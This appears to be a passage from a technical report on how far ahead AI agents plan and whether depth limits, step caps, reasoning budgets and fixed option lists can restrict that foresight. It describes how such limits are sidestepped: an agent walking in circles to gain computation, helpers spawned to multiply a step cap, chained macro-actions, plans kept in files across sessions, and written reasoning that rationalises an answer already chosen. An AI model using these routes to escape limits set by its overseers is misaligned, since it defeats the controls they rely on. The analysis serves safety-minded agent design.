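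Letting the network run for six extra steps before its first move improved its plans and raised its success rate by 4.7%. The trained agent also gained extra computation by sometimes walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. A limit on computation per action therefore doesn't determine how much an agent can plan if it can take harmless actions while its plan develops.

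*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them store the plan. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps up to the end of the level. Clearing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

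The connections between the grids encode how each action changes a position, so the network had learned part of a world model. These connections extend a path one square at a time and remove its last few steps if it runs into an obstacle. When the researchers made them 1.4 times stronger, the agent could plan further ahead than it had needed to in training. It could solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

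These are small networks that play one game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

### Rhymes that a language model plans in advance

Language models learn by predicting the next token, but a good prediction can require looking further ahead. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in the right sound, and a writer who thinks about the rhyme only at the last word may have no suitable word left.

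Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied lookahead in the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used a method that breaks the model's activations into simpler components and traces how they influence one another. In a couplet described in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended with "grab it". By the line break, the model's activations already represented words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit", and the model then wrote a second line leading to that word.

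*What's the Plan?* (2026) tested many language models with simpler methods and found patterns similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering a model's activations could change which rhyme it produced or how it answered a question. These results are stronger evidence than a single worked example, which *What's the Plan?* describes as qualitative, but they still concern plans for one word, usually less than a line ahead.

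### How far ahead a model's activations reach

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this reasoning and its conclusion a probe can predict from the activations at each token. They used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on the study's 12 tasks.

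One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The models worked through the list one digit at a time. These are the probe's results for the smaller model, where guessing gives 50%:

| Point in the reasoning | Probability the probe gave to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits left to count | 49% |
| Two left | 51% |
| One left | 51% |
| All counted | 97% |

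Qwen3-32B showed the same jump. The whole list was in its input from the start, so its activations could in principle have contained the answer much earlier. But this task is a severe test of foresight, because each remaining occurrence of the digit reverses the answer. A count that leaves out even one digit therefore gives no information about the final result.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues think this reflects a rough impression rather than a plan, because these early predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. The early signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the chain of thought. Qwen3-32B skipped it when the signal was confident, which was the case for 16% of the questions in one common-sense test. Its average accuracy over all tasks fell by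 only 0.03 percentage points.

They also tried to predict the words of the reasoning. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. The probe could predict further ahead on tasks with regular, repetitive solutions. It could rarely predict the total length of the reasoning, except on tasks where the length of the question indicated it.

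The evidence comes from probes without interventions, so it can't show which information the models used. A probe can also miss information that the activations store in a form it can't decode. But the results are compatible with the rhyme experiments, because a model can prepare a word near the end of the current line without planning several pages of reasoning.

### Search trees from a game of four-in-a-row

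A written chain of thought can contain lookahead, such as "if I play here, the opponent will block there". *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on this lookahead. The test used four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. This game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to rely on memorised games.

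The researchers entered 27 models, counting some twice because they ran them at two levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The entrants included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The main analysis therefore covers the 14 entrants with full traces, which came from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

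GPT-5 converted each of the 9,696 available traces into a search tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. For 140 traces that a person also converted by hand, the two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. Most of the remaining trees differed only slightly.

The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies, depending on the model. An earlier study put human players at 4 to 6 plies, with experts looking further ahead. The comparison is approximate because the human depths come from a mathematical model fitted to people's moves, not from a record of what they considered.

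Models with larger trees tended to win more often, apparently because they considered more first moves. After the researchers accounted for the number of first moves, tree depth did not help predict a model's win rate.

### Which part of the tree predicts the move

To find out how the trees related to the models' choices, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for scoring moves. All used the same kind of formula to judge a position, based on features such as three pieces in a row. Suppose a trace considers two moves:

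| Move | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |

A *full-tree* rule uses minimax to pass the deepest scores back up, so it selects B. A *myopic* rule scores each first move only by the position right after it, so it selects A. A third rule gives weight γ to the score from deeper in the tree and 1 − γ to the position's own score. Move A then scores 6 − 5γ and move B scores 4 − γ, so the rule selects A if γ is below 0.5. In a longer line, a leaf at depth d has weight γ^(d − 1), much as a discount factor weights later rewards.

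The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study of people, the full-tree rule had done better.

The scoring formula came from research on human players, so it might have suited shallow positions better than deep ones. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general formula. The myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ was no longer near zero for three of the 13: GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (0.21) and medium effort (0.44), and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (0.23). Those models may have made some use of deeper positions.

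### Removing parts of the reasoning

The researchers then edited traces from three models and had each model choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it. This alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of cases. The table shows what happened when they also removed the discussion of the chosen move and then put parts of it back:

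| Discussion of the chosen move | Move changed, first model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All removed | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Paragraphs that consider only first moves restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Paragraphs about the opponent's replies restored as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Removing the longest discussion of a move the model had not chosen changed its decision in at most 1.2% of cases. Almost all of the written reasoning's effect on the choice came from paragraphs about first moves.

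This doesn't fully rule out a role for deeper lookahead. A paragraph that concludes "this square looks strong" mentions only a first move, so the researchers would have restored it even if the model had reached that conclusion by considering several replies. The model could also have worked out some replies without writing them down when it chose again. The test shows only that the model didn't need to see the deeper analysis again to repeat its choice, not that the analysis had never mattered.

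Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep positions could be sensible if the models often predict them wrongly. Jiang and colleagues gave a similar reason for using a lower discount factor with an inaccurate world model. Chen and colleagues studied only one game, and training that rewards models for using deeper lookahead might change their result.

### Written depth and actual depth

The length of the lookahead in a trace is an unreliable measure of how far ahead a model plans. It can be too high, as the four-in-a-row results suggest, because a model may write out replies that have little influence on its move. It can also be too low, because a network may look ahead without writing anything. Leela's network and the Sokoban agent produce no text, yet interventions on their internal plans change their actions.

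A trace can also give the wrong order of events, presenting a conclusion as the result of steps that it helped to produce. *What's the Plan?* cites earlier experiments in which researchers biased language models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified it, which suggests that the answer was influencing the text before the model stated it.

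## Actions that last many steps

A search's depth is the number of successive choices it considers, and a choice can last longer than one step. Suppose a planner in the Work and Build example has two choices, each nineteen steps long. It can work for nineteen steps and earn 19, or build for nine steps and then run the result for ten, earning 5 per step for a total of 50. A planner that compares these two choices searches to a depth of 1 and chooses to build. A planner that picks one step at a time needs a depth of at least 12 to make the same choice.

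A *macro-action*, or *option*, is a course of action that lasts many steps but counts as one choice. Macro-actions let a shallow search take account of distant rewards even if every leaf value is zero.

### What defines an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard definition, which has three parts:

- The *initiation set* contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
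- The option's own policy picks the actions while the option is running.
- The *termination condition* gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

An option for opening a door, for example, is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the handle, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action is an option that always ends after one step, so a planner can mix single actions with longer options. A language-model agent also takes a macro-action when it makes one tool call that runs a whole program.

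In the simplest kind of option, the termination condition depends only on the current state, so the option can't have a time limit. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options that keep track of what has happened since they started, so that they can stop after a set number of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions other termination conditions, including learned distributions of how long an option lasts and waiting for a particular event.

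### Planning with different durations

To plan with an option, the planner has to predict the reward r that the agent collects along the way (already discounted), the number of steps k that the option takes, and the state s′ in which it ends. The value of a state is then

V(s) = the highest available average of r + γ^k·V(s′),

where the average covers everything that might happen while the option runs. With k = 1, this is the ordinary Bellman update.

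If each option lasts twenty steps, a search of depth 3 covers 60 steps. Choosing among four options each time gives 64 possible plans, compared with about 10^36 when choosing among four single actions at every step.

The exponent k counts steps, so macro-actions don't weaken a discount factor as they weaken a depth limit. That changes if a programmer multiplies by γ once per choice:

| Rule for a planner of depth 1 | Work for 19 steps | Build for 9, run for 10 | Choice |
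|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 19 | 50 | Build |
| γ = 0.9 for every step | 8.6 | 12.6 | Build |
| γ = 0.8 for every step | 4.9 | 3.0 | Work |
| γ = 0.8 for every choice | 19 | 50 | Build |

### Hand-written and learned macro-actions

Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They wrote eight options by hand, two for each room, each taking the agent to one of the room's two exits. The planner starts with values of zero everywhere except at the goal, then updates every state in repeated passes.

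With single actions, the area with accurate values grew by one cell per pass. With the hallway options and a goal in one of the hallways, the first pass produced accurate values in both rooms next to the goal, and the second produced them in every state. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) gives the general rule that, in problems without randomness, the number of passes needed to find a policy equals the number of options that policy carries out before the end.

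When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single actions. With both, it had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth pass. The researchers also warn that extra options can slow planning, for example if the planner's initial values are too high.

Programs can also find their own options. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes algorithms that learn all three parts of an option from experience, mainly to help agents explore. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) studies how to find the set of options that lets a planner finish in the fewest passes. This goal is awkward for a designer who relies on a depth limit, because a better set of options makes each unit of depth reach further ahead.

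### One planner that sets goals for another

Many recent robot planners work at two levels. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and three universities, describes a planner that is given a picture of the desired result and has to achieve it. It uses two world models that both represent states as lists of numbers. One predicts the result of the next short step, and the other predicts the result of a whole macro-action.

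1. The high-level planner searches for a few macro-actions that would end close to the goal.
2. The first state it predicts along the way becomes a subgoal.
3. The low-level planner searches for single actions that would reach the subgoal.
4. The robot carries out the first of these actions, and both levels plan again.

A network learns the macro-actions by compressing stretches of recorded movement into short codes (four numbers each for the robot arm). The high-level planner then searches over these codes.

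The researchers compared this arrangement with planning at the low level only:

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm, pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push a T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Find a way through the hardest mazes | 44% | 83% |

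The cup task resembles Build. To pick up the cup, the arm first has to move away from the position in the goal picture, so the score gets worse before it gets better. The single-level planner got stuck on this in all 50 trials. The two-level planner got past it, and on the simulated tasks it matched or beat the single-level planner with up to three times less computation.

Part of the improvement comes from better predictions. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level model needs up to 16 predictions in a row, each with its own error, while the high-level model needs one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model beyond about one and a half. *HaM-World* attributed the poor results of long windows to accumulated prediction errors, so macro-actions weaken one practical reason for keeping a window short. *A Definition and Roadmap for World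 Models* (2026) argues that such high-level models make long plans practical by changing the unit of planning, not by simulating more steps. It also warns that planners tend to exploit errors in a learned model, much as they seek out overestimated leaf values.

Compressing each macro-action into a learned code also raised the planner's success rate on medium-difficulty mazes from 52% to 95%. Without the codes, each macro-action was a plain list of its single actions, which gave the planner far more numbers to search over.

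Like a leaf value, the subgoal gives a high score to states that are useful for a goal far outside the low-level planner's short window. An inspector who looked only at that planner might wrongly conclude that the robot is short-sighted.

Other groups have built similar planners. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds a high-level model to an existing single-level planner and describes states the same way at both levels, while *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) gives each level its own description. In *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, Yoon and Cho (2025) made planning up to 100 times faster without losing performance. They did this by both making the simulated paths coarser and running many searches in parallel, so the figure doesn't measure the savings from longer steps alone.

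### Models that jump to a distant state

A world model can also predict a later state without predicting the steps in between. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the *gamma-model*, which outputs a state the agent might be in at a random future time if it follows a given policy. That time is when the agent stops, with γ as the chance of continuing after each step, as in the example of the robot that might break.

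These predictions are enough to calculate long-run value, because the discounted sum of rewards equals the average reward in the predicted states multiplied by the average lifetime, 1/(1−γ). For Build with γ = 0.9, the chance of lasting through the nine building steps is 38.7%, so the average reward is 0.387 × 5 = 1.94. Multiplying this by the average lifetime of 10 gives 19.4, as before.

*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) points out that a model that predicts one step at a time needs n predictions to look n steps ahead, whereas a gamma-model needs one. Like a value function, a gamma-model contains information about the distant future, but it isn't tied to any particular reward. A planner whose world model jumped many steps ahead in one prediction would therefore still be far-sighted if its designer set every leaf value to zero.

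The model learns from single steps. The training target is the next state in a fraction 1−γ of the examples, and the model's own prediction from that next state in the rest. Errors therefore build up during training instead of planning, and earlier jump models had trouble predicting accurately more than 20 to 50 steps ahead.

In *Temporal Difference Flows*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem with flow matching, which turns random noise into a prediction through a series of small changes. In a simulated maze, their models stayed accurate up to an effective horizon of 100 steps. They then used the models to choose among 256 pretrained policies at every step, scoring each by the average reward in 128 predicted states. Across 22 tasks, this improved performance by about 30% over the policy the agent would otherwise have used.

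That planner makes one jump for each policy it considers. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) chain several jumps, so the agent can follow one policy for a while and then switch to another. For most of the maze tasks, they planned to a depth of five jumps, with effective horizons of 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 steps, or about 500 steps in total. With one type of policy, they used 24 jumps of 25 steps each, or about 600 steps.

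On the long tasks, chaining policies improved on planning with single actions by 201% on average, and on committing to one policy by 89%. In the hardest block-moving task, which has four cubes, the planner succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 9% and 0% for two methods that learn a hierarchy during training. One type of policy never solved this task by itself but succeeded 76% of the time when the planner chained several of its behaviours.

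The length of each jump depends on the chance of switching to the next policy after every step. If that chance is 100%, each choice lasts one step and the method becomes ordinary model predictive control. Lowering the chance makes each choice last longer on average, so the same program can plan five or five hundred steps ahead with the same number of choices.

### Counting steps instead of choices

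The most direct remedy is to limit the number of elapsed steps. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, give a formula that does this. Let h be the number of steps that have passed when an option starts and h′ the number when it ends. Then

V(s, h) = the highest available average of r + V(s′, h′), with V(s, H) = 0.

Rewards after step H don't count, however few choices the agent has made. The formula describes a fixed lifetime, but a planner can turn it into a moving horizon by resetting h to zero each time it plans. With H = 5, building for nine steps and then running the result for ten earns 0 within the limit, while working for all nineteen steps earns 5, so the planner chooses to work.

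Macro-actions still save computation under this rule. A plan covering H steps needs roughly H/d macro-actions, where d is their average duration, so a designer can search a 60-step window using plans of three 20-step macro-actions.

The planner needs to know how long each option takes. *PDDL2.1* (2011), a language for describing planning problems, requires a plan to give the duration of every lasting action. Planners that use these durations can compare plans by total execution time, as *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* (2011) describes. But the duration may depend on details that the planner doesn't work out. *BiPOP* (2026), a planner for two-armed robots, gives every action the same duration because the real time depends on the path and speed that a lower layer will choose. The length of a plan is then its number of parallel steps, so a limit on that length would again count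 choices rather than time.

Durations can also be random. An option with a 2% chance of ending at each step lasts 50 steps on average, but about 13% of the time it lasts more than 100. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) compares agents over equal amounts of time because the total time after a given number of choices can vary with the policy. A strict limit has to stop counting at step H in each simulated future, because a single run can last longer than the average.

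Limiting how many steps count toward the score doesn't stop an option that is already running. Suppose the first building step brings a one-off payment of 6. Over five steps, building earns 6 and working earns 5, so the planner starts the nineteen-step building option. If the agent must finish any option it starts, it will complete the factory, although none of the factory's income counted in the decision. If it plans again after one step, the payment is in the past, building scores 0 against 5 for working, and the agent goes back to work.

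Sutton and colleagues recommend interrupting options for a different reason. They prove that an agent does at least as well if it drops an option whenever another choice has a higher value. For a short-sighted agent, the same check returns control to the planner before the option can carry out a long project.

### Capping durations and fixing the list

A designer could instead cap each macro-action at L steps. A search of depth D then covers at most D × L steps, so a depth of 3 and a cap of 20 give at most 60 steps.

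The cap doesn't have to reduce performance if the planner can make more choices. *SAGE* (2026), another two-level robot planner, divided a 75-step block-pushing task into three options of 25 steps and succeeded 76% of the time. With five options of 15 steps, it succeeded 86% of the time, because it could observe the block and plan again more often. With options of 25, 20, 15 and 15 steps, it succeeded 84% of the time, but with the same options in reverse order, it succeeded 70% of the time. The three-option and five-option versions both cover 75 steps, so a developer who shortens the options to improve performance may also add more of them and leave the total window unchanged.

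Even a firm cap can fail if the planner compares choices of different lengths. A plain cutoff of eleven steps rules out Build, because Build earns 10 in that time and Work earns 11. But a planner of depth 1 with a cap of eleven steps per macro-action might have only "work for five steps" and "build for nine, run for two" on its list. It would compare 5 with 10 and build. The cap has to be nine steps or less to rule out Build whatever else is on the list, so that no single macro-action reaches the first payment. A cap is therefore safer as an addition to counting elapsed steps than as a replacement for it.

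The third remedy is to fix the set of permitted macro-actions. Sutton and colleagues point out that two options carried out in a row form a new option. An agent that can add to its own list could therefore join ten 20-step options into one 200-step option without changing its search depth. A fixed list prevents this, and if it is short, like the list of eight hallway options, people can easily check each entry.

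Most of the recent planners have no such list. Meta's high-level planner searches over continuous codes. Its developers keep the search close to the codes from training, but nobody has given each code a meaning. In the experiments with chained jumps, each policy is pretrained to reach a particular state, so there are as many policies as states. A designer could still restrict where each option may start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a framework in which the agent can choose only options whose initiation set includes its current state. The agent then follows the chosen option until the option's ending rule applies or the episode ends, so the designer also needs to check the ending rules.

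A fixed list can also leave out actions that the task needs, as the hallway options did when the goal was in the middle of a room.

### Options that were trained on long-run reward

All three remedies limit the planner, but the option's own policy may already favor distant rewards. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) treats the options' policies and ending rules as parts of one system with a single expected discounted return. Training on that return can shape an option's individual actions to bring rewards long after the option ends.

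In the chained-jump experiments, Farebrother and colleagues used five types of pretrained policy and trained three of them with discount factors between 0.99 and 0.997, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 to about 333 steps. Their comparison planner chooses single actions, but it also draws its candidates from these policies. A planner limited to one-step choices would therefore still choose among actions that training had selected for their distant results.

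A planner that counts reward only from the first five elapsed steps can reject a far-sighted option if another option earns more in those steps. For example, an option that only builds scores 0, so the planner chooses Work. But the planner can still choose a far-sighted option if every available option is far-sighted, or if two options earn the same within the five steps and only one also prepares for later.

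An option with a skilled enough policy can even earn more than the planner's single actions within the horizon. Suppose the option earns 1.3 per work step instead of 1, but spends every fifth step building, which earns nothing. Over any five steps it earns 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, while five single work actions earn 5. If the option resumes where it left off, the planner can't avoid the building step by interrupting the option. When that step is due, one ordinary work step followed by the option earns 1 + 0 + 3 × 1.3 = 4.9, which is less than the 5.2 from continuing. The agent therefore keeps following the option and completes its ninth building step after 45 steps. Each plan covers exactly five steps, and no macro-action needs to last longer than that.

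To prevent this, a designer could train each option only on rewards that arrive while it is running. Drappo and colleagues consider options trained separately over a fixed number of steps, and explain that this can hurt performance because the option gets no feedback about what happens after it ends. An option for crossing a room might learn to reach the nearest exit, even if the other exit leads to the goal. To get good results for the whole task, they have to assume that the best policy under each option's reward matches the best policy for the full problem. An option trained on such a reward acts as a far-sighted agent would, even though its training covered only a few steps.

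## Reasoning budgets, step caps and restarts in language-model agents

Most language-model agents have no search tree, so their developers have no depth setting to lower. They instead limit things such as how much text the model may write, how many actions it may take and how much a run may cost. These limits restrict how much work an agent can do, but do not directly restrict how distant an outcome it can work towards.

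### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a *harness*, ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools and enforces limits. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test. The harness repeats four steps:

1. Send the model its *context*, the text it can read, which contains the instructions and a record of the run so far.
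2. Let the model write out its reasoning and then name a tool to use, such as "run the test".
3. Run the tool.
4. Add the result (here, an error message) to the context and return to step 1.

The run ends when the model gives a final answer instead of calling a tool, or when it reaches a limit.

As in receding-horizon planning, the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. But the loop doesn't require the model to simulate the future. The model may consider results ten steps away or no future results at all. It may also write about later moves that have little effect on its choice, as the models playing four-in-a-row apparently did.

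### What each limit restricts

A *reasoning budget* limits how much text or computation a model may use for thinking before it acts. A *step cap* limits how many actions or model calls an agent may make in one run. Developers also limit the context length and each run's duration and cost.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Written reasoning before an action | Lookahead inside the network, or in notes and tool calls |
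| Tool calls | Number of actions in a run | How long each action lasts and what it starts |
| Context length | How much text the model can read at once | What the agent saves in files and reads later |
| Wall-clock time | Duration of the run | How many agents work at once, and what continues afterwards |
| Money | Total use of the model and paid services | What the agent spends it on |

A spending limit restricts long runs more than the price of a single step suggests, because the model rereads its context at every step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million tokens the models read and $40 per million they write. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context and rereading is not discounted, the model reads about 2.6 million tokens over 50 steps, which costs $20, and 10.1 million over 100 steps, which costs $81. Doubling the number of steps therefore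 roughly quadruples the cost of reading.

An agent can stay far below all five limits and still pursue a distant outcome. An agent asked to choose a pension fund might think for 300 tokens, make one tool call and finish within a minute for a few cents, although it is trying to improve an outcome forty years away. Another agent might spend a week renaming a million photos without considering anything beyond the next file.

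A limit can still change an agent's plans if the agent knows about it. An agent with 20 steps left has a reason not to start a job that needs 30. This resembles the vacuum cleaner with a fixed lifetime, which stops recharging near its end date. The difference is that the vacuum cleaner's rewards stop at that date, while the pension agent's task is about what happens long after its run.

### A step has no fixed length

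A tool call is a macro-action. Listing the files in a folder takes a fraction of a second, while running a program can take days if the program trains a neural network. The program may also perform thousands of actions that the agent would otherwise have taken one at a time.

A call can also start another agent. If an agent with a cap of 20 steps uses every step to start a helper with its own cap of 20, the helpers can take 400 steps in total. If the helpers do the same, the next level can take 8,000. No agent exceeds its cap, so a developer who wants to limit the whole project has to count steps across all the agents.

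The amount of work in a typical step also changes as models improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For instance, they can often write a piece of code in one go, while a person would write it bit by bit. A step cap that was too low for a job last year may therefore be high enough for a better model this year.

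### Raising the step cap

Models differ greatly in how much a step cap affects them. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated information. In one kind of task, another agent reports that a software update has worked and recommends sending users to it, while a dashboard shows that the update is failing. The tested model has to check the dashboard and undo the update. Some tasks also require it to hand over to another agent or release a lock on a shared file.

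The reference solutions averaged about 10 steps, and the standard cap was 20. At the highest thinking setting, Claude Opus 5 reached the cap in 0.5% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it in 89.2%, often because it repeated the same tool calls.

Lai and colleagues then raised the cap. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained less than 2 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved much more:

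| Step cap | Tasks Gemini 3.8 Flash completed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.8% |
| 40 | 29.2% |
| 60 | 30.7% |

The higher cap also reduced the cost per completed task by 21%, to $3.50, because the agent abandoned fewer tasks halfway. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of tasks and averaged 26.1 steps, so its cap must have been higher than that of the models limited to 20 steps. This difference makes the ranking at the top less informative.

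A cap of 20 steps thus barely affected one model and eliminated more than half of another's successes. It didn't make either model short-sighted, because the tests score an agent after it stops, by checking the final state of the computer and a log of the agent's actions. A lower cap gives the agent fewer steps to reach that state but doesn't change what the tests measure.

Running out of steps doesn't explain the most common failures either. Even the best models failed more than 58% of the checks on closing actions, such as releasing a lock. GPT-6 Astra reached its cap in only 1.0% of tasks and often stopped by itself before finishing the handover.

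### More thinking, mixed results

Developers often control thinking with an effort level instead of an exact number of tokens. Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, tells developers to adjust the effort level if easy requests take too long. Lai and colleagues ran many of their models at three levels. These are the shares of tasks that five of them completed:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
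|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Most of these percentages have a standard error of 1.4 to 1.8 points, so the differences for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 clearly benefited from more thinking, which doesn't fit well with the paper's general conclusion that extra thinking brings small or inconsistent gains. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with more thinking, which Lai and colleagues attribute to repetitive reasoning that left too few steps for useful actions.

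Across models with a cap of 20, those that spent a larger share of their tokens on reasoning tended to complete fewer tasks (a correlation of about −0.70). Claude Opus 5 spent 8.8% of its tokens on reasoning, while Gemini 3.5 Flash spent 90.5%. A weak model may need more reasoning and still fail, so the correlation doesn't show that reasoning caused the failures. The change within Gemini 3.5 Flash is better evidence of causation because only the effort level differed.

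The result for Claude Opus 5 matters most to someone who wants to restrict an agent. At low effort, the model used 29% fewer tokens than at high effort and still completed nearly as many tasks. The experiment didn't measure how far ahead any model looked, so it can't show whether less thinking means less foresight. A model may also do some of its thinking elsewhere, such as in code comments. Similarly, the Sokoban agent gained extra computation by walking in circles.

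### Giving an agent a planning horizon

A language-model agent can also have a real planning horizon if its harness includes a search. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built a method of this kind called FLARE. It chooses each action as follows:

1. A language model proposes a small number of possible actions.
2. Monte Carlo tree search simulates what could follow from them, to a depth of three steps by default.
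3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each as a whole. If a path closely resembles an earlier one, the program reuses the earlier score.
4. The program passes the scores back to the first actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest average.
5. The agent observes the new state and plans again.

In the main tests, an agent answered questions by following links in a database of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for instance, it has to go from the film to the director and then to a birthplace. Following a link from the film to where it was shot might look promising at first but lead to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call such an action a "myopic trap", and they constructed some to test how often each method would choose one as its first step.

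They compared FLARE with three simpler methods. The first picks the action with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by adding up immediate scores. The third method simulates a few steps ahead without FLARE's full search. The accuracy figures are averages over two existing agent designs and four models from 2024 (two sizes of LLaMA, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o):

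| Method | Accuracy on CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% |

Beam search improved accuracy but chose traps more often than the simplest method did. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with the right action, and all failed when forced into the trap. Most of the advantage of looking ahead therefore came from choosing the right first action.

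In five of six comparisons, the smallest model, LLaMA 8B, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did when it picked the option with the best immediate score. In the sixth, LLaMA 8B scored 58.1% and GPT-4o scored 58.2%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses actions by their immediate scores can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, and they conclude that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning. A one-step planner loses reward in the same way when it rejects Build.

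The proof, however, covers scores that need not contain any information about the future. A model that has learned how valuable building is could give Build the higher score without simulating anything, just as a good leaf value makes a one-step planner far-sighted. A second test suggests that training can have this effect. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the success rates were:

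| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and acting | 61.3% |
| ReAct with tree search, carrying out whole plans | 73.5% |
| ReAct with FLARE, replanning after each action | 77.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting | 77.4% |

The trained model did almost as well as FLARE without a search tree. Setting FLARE's depth to 1 would therefore limit the search but not what the model had already learned about later consequences. The language model that scores the simulated paths could also favour a path because of where it seems to be leading, and its score would then work like a leaf value.

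### Plans that outlast a session

A search tree disappears once the agent chooses an action, but a plan in a file can last for months. Developers of coding agents use such files because large projects don't fit into one context. An engineering post by Anthropic describes two ways to continue when the context fills up. *Compaction* replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A *context reset* clears the context and starts a new agent, which reads a hand-off file describing the current state and next steps.

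Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it seemed to be near the end of its context. Compaction didn't solve this, so Anthropic used context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic went back to running one continuous session with compaction.

Anthropic's earlier harness began with an agent that turned a product description into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session. The later harness had three agents:

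- The *planner* expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product.
- The *generator* wrote the code, one feature at a time.
- The *evaluator* clicked through the running program, looked for bugs and sent failed work back.

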